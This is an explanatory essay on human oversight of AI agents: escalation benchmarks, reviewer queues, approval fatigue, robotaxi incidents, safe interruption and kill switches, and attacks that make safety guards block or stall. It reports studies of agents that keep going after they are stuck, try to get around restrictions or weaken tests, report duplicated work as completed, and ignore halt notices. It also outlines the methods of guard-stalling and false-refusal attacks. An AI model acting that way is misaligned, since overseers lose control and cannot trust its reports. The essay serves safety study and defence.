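An agent can ask about missing information only if it notices the gap. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents do this on 300 programming and database tasks. They started with tasks that leading models can usually solve, then removed, made vague or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a missing fact only if the question was about it. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

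| Model | Database tasks solved, full information → having to ask | Programming tasks solved, full information → having to ask | Gaps resolved, database / programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% → 39% | 69% → 9% | 61% / 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% → 35% | 85% → 5% | 59% / 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% → 17% | 67% → 1% | 23% / 27% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% → 5% | 67% → 2% | 14% / 24% |

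Much of this collapse occurs because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If it resolves each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, it resolves all four in only 14% of attempts. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost always failed when they didn't ask. Everyday work usually has fewer gaps, and more guesses are good enough, so agents would fail less often there. Newer models may also do better than these four.

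An agent that checked the request only before starting work would miss most of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved only 11% of the gaps in database tasks when it could read the task but not explore the database, compared with 61% when it could do both. Similarly, the refund agent learns that there are two lamps only when it opens the order.

Agents can also ask too many questions. The benchmark therefore combines the share of gaps resolved with the share of questions that were relevant, using the harmonic mean, which stays low if either share is low. An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps but asks 50 questions, 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%.

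The GPT models rarely asked a human and instead carried on with wrong assumptions. Claude was better at recognising that it was stuck, but often submitted its work anyway.

Training can make an agent better at asking questions. The researchers rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for each useful question and for the share of gaps it found, and penalised irrelevant questions. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming. The test used only 30 tasks in each field, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

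### Agents that see the dead end and carry on

Some obstacles are easy to notice because the agent gets an error message. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents usually gather enough evidence to tell that they are stuck but carry on anyway, a problem it calls the *evidence-action gap*.

The researchers took 102 programming repairs and interfered with the environment in one of twelve ways, for example by making the source files read-only. For each obstacle, they specified what an agent would have to see before it could reasonably conclude that it needed outside help. Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps.

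When the obstacle was permanent, agents had enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and about a third used up all their steps. Some tried to get around the restriction or weaken the tests they were supposed to pass. Every detected attempt came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

The researchers then added a tool for escalating to a human, with instructions on when to use it.

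| Runs with a permanent obstacle | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Finished within ten steps of that evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Made an unsafe attempt after that evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Even without the tool, the agents could end a run honestly by reporting that they had not verified their work. The instructions may account for part of the effect, but the improvement is still large for a change that takes little effort.

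The tool did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder-30B used it in only a fifth of the runs where the model needed help. In a separate set of tasks, a program that watched for patterns of errors and reminded the agent to review what it could still do raised this model's escalation rate from 16% to 43%. When an escalation led to the environment being repaired, the agent could finish the job, and its success rate rose from 8% to 22%.

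The tool also caused some agents to give up too early. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent escalated without changing any code, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Terra's success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70% to 64%, but the drop was not statistically significant. When a fault may be temporary, an agent should therefore retry the call before it asks for help.

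A person who receives an escalation also needs to know what the agent has already done. For a refund, they would most need to know whether the agent had already sent a payment. Chen and colleagues had a language model grade 3,149 of the agents' requests for help. Nearly all described the obstacle and the help needed, but 36% left the agent's progress partly unclear.

Many safety tests would not detect an agent that carries on too long. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 102 agent-safety evaluations and found that only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome. In 79 of the 102, an agent that ran out of steps or time counted as an ordinary failure.

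### Reviewers as a queue

Escalated cases wait in a queue when reviewers are busy, but the escalation rule treats the cost of a review as fixed. If the refund agent escalates 2% of its 10,000 daily requests and each review takes 10 minutes, the staff have 33 hours of work a day. At 6%, they have 100 hours.

Suppose the shop has five reviewers working the same eight-hour shift, for a total of 40 hours of review time a day. The table estimates how long a case waits for a reviewer, using a standard queueing model in which cases arrive at random during the shift and some take longer to review than others.

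| Requests escalated | Work per day | Share of staff time used | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 17 hours | 42% | 14 seconds |
| 2% | 33 hours | 83% | 7 minutes |
| 2.2% | 37 hours | 92% | 19 minutes |
| 2.3% | 38 hours | 96% | 43 minutes |
| 6% | 100 hours | 250% | Grows every day |

Raising the escalation rate from 2% to 2.3% gives reviewers 15% more work but makes the average wait almost six times as long. Idle time in a quiet period can't be used later, and near full capacity reviewers have little spare time to clear the backlog from a busy one. Above 2.4% they can't keep up, and at 6% the queue grows by 360 cases a day.

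A slightly more cautious model could therefore overwhelm reviewers who had been coping well. Better escalation messages would help. If they cut the average review from 10 minutes to 8, the same five people could handle 300 cases a day instead of 240.

Waiting also lowers the threshold. If a long queue adds $5 in complaints and lost goodwill to each escalation, asking costs $10 instead of $5, and the threshold falls from 95% to 90%. The agent should therefore ask less often when the reviewers are busy. The shop would make more mistakes on those days, but escalating more to avoid them would cost more than the mistakes themselves.

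#### When nobody answers

The shop also has to decide what happens if no reviewer responds in time. A time-out should not normally count as approval, because the agent asked when acting seemed too risky and still has no new information about the case. For most refunds, a sensible default is to hold the payment, tell the customer about the delay and move the case up the queue. If the agent paid automatically after a time-out, fraudsters could get money by flooding the queue with doubtful claims.

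Holding the payment is the wrong default when delay would do more damage than a mistake. If the agent is 90% sure, paying now has an expected loss of $10. Waiting another day for a $5 review is worse if the delay costs more than $5, because the total then exceeds $10. The shop might reasonably pay small claims after two days and hold large ones until someone has checked them.

The shop's records should also distinguish a time-out from a decision. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard way of recording work shared by people and agents, which would distinguish an agent's deliberate choice to abstain or escalate from silence, a time-out or a failure. The protocol is still a draft, but the distinction is already useful. If the shop's log marks a timed-out case as reviewed, managers will think someone approved a payment that nobody looked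 at.

### Approval fatigue

Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but does not guarantee good answers. When a tool keeps asking people to approve its actions, they stop paying close attention, an effect that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so a test with dangerous commands gives better evidence of how well people review them. In one such test, reported by the software site Hyrax, people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier caught 89%. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for automated review,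 but the gap between people and the classifier is very large.

Inattentive reviewers make escalation less worthwhile. If a reviewer catches only a share k of the agent's mistakes, a review prevents an average loss of k(1 − p)c_w, so the agent should ask when

p < 1 − c_l / (k c_w).

With perfect reviewers, the refund agent's threshold is 95%. If they catch 13.6% of mistakes, it falls to 63%. If they catch 5%, it falls to zero, and the shop would do better if the agent never asked. Staff who handle refunds for a living may be more alert than programmers clicking through prompts. The shop could find out by occasionally giving its staff cases with known answers.

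People also seem to pay more attention to questions about a plan than to questions about single steps. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but approve nearly every individual prompt. An agent may therefore get better answers by asking a few questions about the direction of the work than by asking many about single steps.

In Anthropic's field data from February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Scout OS's *The state of AI agents in 2026* reports that by about 750 sessions this share is over 40%, and users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, up from 5%. Experienced users apparently switch from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening when something looks wrong.

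On the hardest tasks, Claude Code pauses to ask a question more than twice as often as humans interrupt it, according to a summary by CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers. The agent's own questions are therefore an important part of oversight. The figures do not measure whether it asks at the right moments, and *HIL-BENCH* suggests that agents often do not.

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for most Claude Code subscribers. They now have fewer prompts to approve, but they depend more on a classifier that missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test.

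### The San Francisco power cut

Queues for human help are hardest to manage when many agents need it for the same reason. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis began to stall in the streets.

Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes asks a person to confirm that it can go. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. The staff who answer do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 staff were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

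Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but that its cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the answers slowed. Some cars stayed at intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot. It had been returning some since about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities.

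Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. The company logged 1,593 stops there of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without help. One car could stop several times, so some accounts were wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled cars. Some of the stops also had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

The delays affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on the company's line for emergency services, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation, according to the county transport authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (SFCTA, 2026).

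Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Waymo's figures mostly support him. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and more than 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. So many of the requests were probably unnecessary, although Waymo says that confirming this would require an expert review of each stop.

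The cars' default of waiting until they got an answer also made the shortage of reviewers worse. Waiting is safe in a parking space but not in front of an ambulance, and some stalled taxis blocked others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

Waymo's main fixes reduce how often its cars ask staff for help. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and lets them cross dark intersections with fewer requests. It also gets an alert when such requests suddenly increase. Waymo told the city that it had also improved staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether it has enough people. Seven companies, including Waymo, answered a US senator's questions about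 remote assistance, but none disclosed how often their staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The refund agent could face a similar surge. If a delivery company loses a lorry full of parcels, 3,000 customers might ask for refunds on the same day. An agent that is 90% sure about each claim would escalate all of them, and staff would need 500 hours to review them at 10 minutes each. But nearly all of the claims depend on whether the parcel was on the lorry. A member of staff could get the list of parcels from the delivery company, and the agent could then use it to pay most of the claims without asking again.

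## How to stop a task that is already under way

An agent that escalates a case can finish its current step before it waits, but an external stop can arrive at any moment. If a refund agent is stopped after sending a $50 refund but before recording it, it may send the refund again when it restarts, which would cost the shop an extra $50. This duplicate payment would not happen if the agent had finished the task, or if it had never started and the shop still owed the refund.

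This accident should be uncommon. If the agent takes one second to record each payment, and its 10,000 daily requests arrive evenly, about one shutdown in nine would happen while a payment was being recorded. But tasks can also be interrupted when connections drop, programs crash, or code that an agent writes fails halfway through.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied how agents recover when their code fails after it has already changed something, such as adding an item to a shopping cart. In records from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, 30 of 143 such recoveries left harm behind. Agents repeated an earlier action in 20 cases, deleted data unrelated to the task in four, and did something new and wrong in six, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. They repaired none of the 30 before the run ended.

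Trofimov and Novikov estimate a harm rate of 24.6% (95% interval: 15.6% to 34.4%) after adjusting for how they drew the sample. Most of the models were old, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and nearly all the cases came from the shopping app. Some of the wrong orders may have been mistakes that the interruption did not cause.

### Payments that may have gone through

The obvious remedy is for the agent to check for the first payment before it sends another. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested this and other remedies in 25,930 simulated runs with nine recent models. Li injected faults into actions such as charging a card or sending an email, then compared the result with a complete record of what had taken effect.

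| What went wrong | Runs with a duplicate, strongest models |
| --- | --- |
| The action took effect but the confirmation got lost | 0.5% |
| The request was still on its way when the agent gave up waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

Checking works in the first case because the agent can find the payment. In the second, the agent finds nothing and sends another payment, and then the first one arrives. Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this. Suppose the first request either has vanished or will take effect in an hour. Until the hour is up, the agent cannot tell which. If it would resend a vanished payment within the hour, it will also resend a late one, and the customer will be paid twice. Waiting longer helps only if the shop knows the maximum delay, and few payment systems publish one.

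A better remedy is to make the payment *idempotent*, so that repeating it has no further effect. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is already idempotent. Sending $50 is not, but a payment company can make it so by accepting an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the shop attaches to each payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the company returns the result of the first and sends no more money. When Li let every action accept a key, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the retry.

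The shop's own software should therefore create and attach the key. In a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, a model that had to supply its own keys did no less harm than before, because it invented a new key for each retry. They also considered making the key from the request's content, so that identical requests would count as one. This would have caught every harmful action in about half of the 30 bad recoveries. But in 30 recoveries, most of them harmless, it would also have treated actions that the task required as duplicates, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it.

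The refund shop would have the same problem if a customer returned two identical lamps, because it would owe two identical payments. A key made from each returned item's own number would allow both payments and still block a repeat of either.

The shop should also regularly compare its payments with its orders, because Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something.

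### Saving progress so that another worker can resume

Idempotency keys help after a restart only if the next worker can find the old key. The shop therefore needs a record outside the agent, which its software updates as the work proceeds:

1. Before paying, the software saves the item number, the amount and the idempotency key.
2. It sends the payment with that key.
3. It saves the payment company's confirmation.
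4. It marks the order as refunded, emails the customer and records that it has done both.

Each entry is a *checkpoint*, a saved point from which work can resume. If a shutdown comes between steps 2 and 3, the next worker finds a key without a confirmation and resends the payment request with the same key. The payment service returns the original confirmation if the payment has already gone through, and otherwise makes the payment. The next worker can be another copy of the agent, a different model or a member of staff. It should reserve the request before resuming it, so that two workers don't resume it at once.

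A checkpoint can be out of date by the time anyone uses it. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a robot that measures out laboratory samples. If the robot restarts and repeats a command whose confirmation was lost, it could double a dose. Someone may also have moved the container, or the sample may have expired. The robot should compare its record with what is in front of it before it continues. The refund agent should also reread the order after a long stop, because the customer may already have got the money back through a bank.

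### Undoing steps, and checking those that cannot be undone

Some tasks cannot be finished, so resuming them doesn't help. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then fails to get a car. The customer has paid for two parts of a trip that cannot go ahead.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long database job into a series of short transactions, together called a *saga*. The database guarantees that either all the transactions finish or it runs *compensating transactions* to make up for those that finished.

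RAC applies this idea to agents. Its software logs each tool call as pending, then as completed or failed. After a failure, it retries if the fault seems temporary, then looks for another suitable tool. If both fail, it works backwards through the log and runs the paired action for each completed step. For the flight, this means calling the cancellation tool with the confirmation reference from the booking. On complex problems, methods that leave recovery to a language model used 1.5 to 8 or more times as much time and text as RAC.

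RAC's main weakness is that it assumes actions with no paired undo changed nothing. Perera and colleagues describe this as a simplification, and it is false for a tool that sends emails. A shutdown can interrupt the undoing too, so the undo steps should also be idempotent, meaning safe to repeat. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents, requires tasks with visible outside effects to be idempotent or have an idempotent rollback.

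Compensation also doesn't always restore the original situation. Li counts a duplicate charge as a failure even if the agent later returns the money, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". A duplicate refund is harder to correct, since the shop has to ask the customer to send money back. The refund agent's actions differ a great deal in this respect:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Precaution |
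| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the order | Nothing to undo | None |
| Mark the order as refunded | Yes, until another system acts on it | Save the old status |
| Send the payment | Only if the customer cooperates | Check the claim first, and use a key |
| Email the customer | No, though it can send a correction | Wait until the payment is confirmed |

Actions that can't be undone should come as late in the task as possible, after every check that might end it. Examples include sending an email, deleting data without a backup, publishing a document and mixing chemicals. Researchers have given recovery little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back.

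### Draining work before a shutdown

An operator who can choose when to shut down an agent can avoid most of these problems by *draining* it. The operator stops sending the agent new tasks and lets it finish the current ones, up to a deadline. If the refund agent has three or four refunds in progress at a time and each takes 30 seconds, it can drain within a minute. A programming agent whose tasks take six hours can't drain that quickly. Its operator would have to set a deadline shorter than six hours, after which the agent saves a checkpoint for each unfinished task and stops.

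Draining suits a software update or a planned outage, when the agent is still working properly. If an attacker has taken control of the refund agent, draining helps the attacker by letting the agent finish its current payments.

Machines that handle objects need a procedure between continuing the task and stopping immediately. *Physical AI* describes a fleet of robots that starts dropping the caps of vials after a software update. The operator gives the affected robots no new work, and each robot keeps hold of its load and moves to a tested stopping position if it can. Staff then inspect any samples that might be spoiled, because going back to the old software won't recover a spilled sample.

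### The Cruise collision and the minimal risk condition

The standard engineering term for a safe state in self-driving cars is *minimal risk condition*. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. J3016 allows a car to reach this condition by stopping in its lane, leaving traffic or driving back to its depot, depending on the fault and the surroundings.

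This definition is loose enough to hide failures. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), proposes distinguishing the condition a damaged system can reach from the condition people should expect of it. In his example, a car hits a deer and loses its sensors. Stopping in its lane may be the best it can do, but a working system would have reached the side of the road, so the system has failed. By the same test, a refund agent that can only stop with payments half recorded has a design fault, even if it stops that way every time.

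On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked too late and ran over her. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the next few seconds from reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Time after impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 1.78 seconds | The car came to a stop |
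| 1.83 seconds | It moved off again to pull over |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connected, with the car already moving |
| 5.8 seconds | The software noticed its wheels slipping and began to stop the car |
| 8.8 seconds | The car stopped for good |

The car wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and did not detect the woman underneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

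Pulling over was meant to make the car safer. Koopman suggests, without direct evidence, that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. He argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote staff despite any pressure to clear the road. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that the car would have stayed where it was, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023).

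If a self-driving car's software can't tell what the car has hit, a short wait is the better default. Blocking a lane for ten seconds while a person looks at the cameras usually causes little trouble, but moving with someone underneath can cause severe injuries within a second or two. Staying still isn't always right, though. When Waymo's taxis waited at dark intersections during the San Francisco power cut, they got in the way of emergency vehicles.

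For some machines, even a short wait can be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics, concludes that no response is safe in every situation. Stopping at once can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with a person. A walking robot that cuts power to its legs falls over, so its designers have to plan how it will get down safely.

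### Whether agents obey an order to halt

To stop a software agent, an operator can ask the model to stop or make the surrounding program stop running the model's actions. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested both. In the first experiment, an agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a notice to halt and run no more commands, either in a command's output or as a message in the conversation. A later experiment repeated the version with the notice in a command's output, using a Google model.

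| Model | Where the notice appeared | Mentioned the notice | Stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The OpenAI models ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining job. When the notice was in the conversation, they tended to finish the work and mention the halt afterwards. GPT-4o mini did obey instructions not to begin, leaving in all 20 runs when a login notice told automated visitors to leave.

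These results are weak evidence about current agents, because the two OpenAI models came out in 2024 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came out in 2025. The task was also short and harmless, so a model that ran two more commands may just have been wrapping up.

It's also unclear how far an agent should obey a notice in command output, because attackers plant instructions there too. Munirathinam accepts that a malicious server could use such a notice to manipulate an agent. If the refund agent halted whenever a customer's message contained the right words, any customer could shut it down.

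Munirathinam then tried a program that watched for the notice and ended the agent's run as soon as it appeared. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, whereas asking the models to stop worked in 28 of 120. The perfect score is unsurprising, since the program left the models no choice. But an immediate cut-off also prevents an agent from taking the smallest step that would leave things in a safe state, which Munirathinam's proposed standard allows. An operator could ask the agent to stop and cut it off a few seconds later, with checkpoints to cover any unfinished work.

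Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that the stop controls in widely used agent frameworks do not always prevent the actions they should. Operators should therefore test these controls before relying on them.

### Choosing how much to stop

An operator who suspects a problem can pause an agent instead of shutting everything down. Bhakti Pitre of ServiceNow argues in Anthony (2026), *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*, that a kill switch should have more settings than on and off. An agent that has stopped producing results may need only a pause while someone investigates. But if an agent may offer discounts of 10% and an attacker has tricked it into offering 100%, the company should "pull the plug". ServiceNow sells software for managing agents, so it has an interest in promoting more complicated controls, but the distinction is useful.

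For the refund agent, the choices might look like this:

| Stop | Work in progress | Who feels it | How to reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit permissions | Continues, but staff approve each payment | Staff, and customers who wait for them | Restore the permission |
| Pause | Waits at the next checkpoint | Every customer with an open request | Resume from the checkpoints |
| Drain | Finishes | New customers | Start sending requests again |
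| Kill | Ends at once, possibly during a payment | All customers, and the accounts staff who trace payments | Reconcile the records, then restart |

The software has to enforce a limit on permissions. Munirathinam also tested a notice asking agents to slow down, which had no measurable effect on how many commands they ran.

The operator also needs to know what else depends on the agent. If the warehouse puts returned goods back on sale only after a refund agent closes the order, pausing that agent will gradually reduce the stock available for sale. Revoking the agent's password or access key can also disrupt other programs that use the same one. Pitre says that ServiceNow's software can map which business processes depend on an agent. A small shop could list them by hand, but should do so in advance because nobody will have time during an incident.

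Operators hesitate when a stop is expensive to reverse, which is reasonable up to a point. As with escalation, a stop is worthwhile when the chance of a real problem exceeds the cost of the stop divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose an alarm suggests that the refund agent is paying fraudsters, and the shop would lose $2,000 before anyone could confirm the fraud. If a pause costs $100 in delays, the shop should pause when it is more than 5% sure. If it can only kill the task, at a cost of $1,000 in lost work and reconciliation, it should wait until it is more than 50% sure. A cheap, reversible stop therefore lets the shop act on much weaker evidence.

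After the collision, Cruise faced a more expensive version of this choice, and it kept its driverless cars on the road while it investigated. According to Koopman, its chief executive justified this by calling the event extremely rare. After a review that took about three weeks, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Another one during those weeks was therefore unlikely, but the company didn't have that estimate when it decided to continue. California suspended its permits on October 24, and two days later Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet.

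Cruise had less drastic options than taking every car off the road. During the pause, its test cars kept running with human supervisors on board. It could have put supervisors in more cars the day after the crash, or set every car to stay still after any collision until a person had checked it.

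## When the safeguard itself causes the outage

A safeguard can also take down a service that nobody has decided to stop. If the safeguard breaks, the service cannot check requests and therefore cannot answer them. An attacker can also make a working safeguard block harmless requests, or keep it so busy that other requests have to wait.

### Google's outage of February 27, 2026

All the Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's platform for renting models, rely on the same safety-filtering service. According to Google Cloud (2026), a change to the filter's configuration made it run faulty code on certain requests. The filter lost capacity, and customers' requests to Gemini began to fail at 4:37 a.m. Pacific time. An automated alarm alerted engineers 17 minutes later. They reversed the change, added capacity and fully restored the service 1 hour 58 minutes after the failures began.

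When the filter failed, Google returned errors instead of unfiltered answers, so customers could not use the models even though Google reports no fault in them. The failure also affected products built on Gemini, including the AI agent in Google's customer support. A second Gemini model as a fallback would have helped little, because both models depended on the same filter.

Google Cloud's status page, *Service Health* (2026), posted its first notice of the outage at 8:12 a.m., 97 minutes after the service had recovered. The error codes could also mislead customers. Those who paid by the request mostly received a 429, which often means that a customer has sent too many requests. It can also mean that Google's shared servers are overloaded, according to Google Cloud's error guide, but a developer might well have checked their own limits first.

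#### How the outage counts

Google's uptime promise counts only error codes in the 500s. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a 429 error caused by a lack of shared capacity does not count against it. Customers who reserve capacity in advance and stay within what they bought generally get a code in the 500s instead, which does count. February had 40,320 minutes, so the 99.5% target allowed 201 minutes of downtime.

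| Customer | Downtime that counts | Uptime for February | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays by the request, gets only 429 errors | None | 100% | None |
| Has reserved capacity, gets 503 errors until 6:00, when most of them ended | 83 minutes | 99.8% | None |
| Worst case: every request returns a 503 until 6:35 | 118 minutes | 99.7% | None |

Under the 99.9% that AWS and Microsoft promise, the last two customers would have earned a 10% credit.

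Google revised its agreement in May and June 2026, after the outage, but the relevant rules seem to be older. *Google Cloud の SLA について表でまとめてみた* (Nakano, 2024), a Japanese list of Google's agreements, gives the same 99.5% target for Gemini. Google Cloud was already excluding these 429 errors in September 2025. In the June version, *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, Google promises only 95% for some models that it offers for a shorter time. At 95%, Google could have had 17 outages of this length in February without owing a credit.

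If the refund shop had used Gemini, about 820 requests would have arrived during the outage. Most of those customers would have got their money two hours late. A live chat agent would have done worse, since few people wait two hours in a chat.

Google has promised stricter checks before it releases such changes. It had a similar failure in June 2025, when a system that checks requests against policies brought down much of Google Cloud. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google had released the faulty code region by region, but it did not run until a later policy change triggered it. A gradual release catches a fault only if something triggers it during the rollout, so tests of a safety filter need to include unusual requests and settings.

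### Attacks that make a guard block harmless requests

Research on attacks against safeguards has mostly concerned jailbreaks, which exploit missed stops. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) studied attacks that exploit false stops. The attacker inserts a short piece of text into other users' requests, for example by tampering with a template that those users' software adds to every prompt. The safeguard then blocks the requests. This is a *denial of service*, an attack that makes a service unavailable to its users.

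The researchers tested three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, and three language models that refuse requests on their own. The table gives the share of harmless requests blocked when the attack had to work across several kinds of task.

| Safeguard | Attacker can read the model's parameters | Attacker can only send it queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 96% | Not reported |
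| Llama Guard 2 | 97% | Not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99% | 85% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Almost 100% | Not reported |
| GPT-3.5 | Not possible | 53% |
| GPT-4o | Not possible | 16% |

Open models are the easiest targets because anyone can study their parameters. The attack worked slightly better on each new version of Llama Guard, which suggests its developers were not testing for it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that using a company's templates to trigger refusals is harder to notice than causing a crash, although an attacker who can edit those templates could do worse things. The added text can be about 30 characters long and look harmless, and each failure looks like an ordinary refusal. Many refusals count as successful responses, so error monitoring may also miss the attack.

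Agents are more exposed because they read material that other people wrote. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes an attack on models that look up information in a database before answering. The attacker plants text in the database that sets off the model's safeguards, so the model refuses to answer questions the attacker has chosen. A seller on an online marketplace might use this to stop a shopping agent from answering questions about a rival's products.

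Images can have the same effect. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered harmless images too slightly for people to notice, causing four image guards to block requests containing them. The attack succeeded 78% to 84% of the time, although the attacker did not know what text would accompany the image. An attacker could post such images publicly and wait for people to use them. The method requires full access to the guard's parameters, so it mainly threatens companies that use open guards.

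Shi and colleagues warn that frustrated users may switch their safeguards off. An attacker who wants to get harmful requests through could therefore start by making the safeguard block harmless ones.

#### Defences

Zhang and colleagues tried two defences designed for jailbreaks. One makes random changes to the prompt, and the other adds protective text. Both made the attack less successful, but with either one in place, the guard caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of ordinary ones.

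For now, the practical defence is to protect the templates from tampering and investigate sudden increases in refusals. The refund shop could send a known harmless request with and without its usual template. If the guard blocks only the version with the template, someone may have tampered with the template, or a recent edit may have accidentally triggered the classifier.

### Attacks that stall the guard

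GPT-4o resisted the attack better than the other models, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that models that reason are harder to confuse. But reasoning takes time, which attackers can also exploit.

Many agents now use a language model as their guard. Before each action, the guard reads what the agent has done so far, writes an analysis and gives a verdict. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, planted text in material that agents read, such as web pages and files, to make this analysis far longer than normal. They developed the text against one open guard, and it also worked on eight other models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The guards wrote 13 to 63 times as much as usual, compared with at most 1.2 times for six older attacks of this type.

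In tests with complete agents, the longest delays ranged from 18 times normal for a desktop agent to 148 times for a system of several agents. At 148 times normal, a two-second check takes almost five minutes. Other agents that share the guard also have to wait, so one planted document can delay agents that never read it. Switching to a more capable guard may not help, because Zhou and colleagues found that some more capable guards produced even longer analyses.

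The obvious remedy is a time limit on each check, but the operator then has to decide what happens when a check times out.

### Failing closed or failing open

A service *fails closed* if it blocks requests when its safeguard isn't working, and *fails open* if it lets them through. Google's service failed closed in February. Zhou and colleagues point out that either choice helps an attacker, who gets past the safeguard if the service fails open and denies honest users access if it fails closed.

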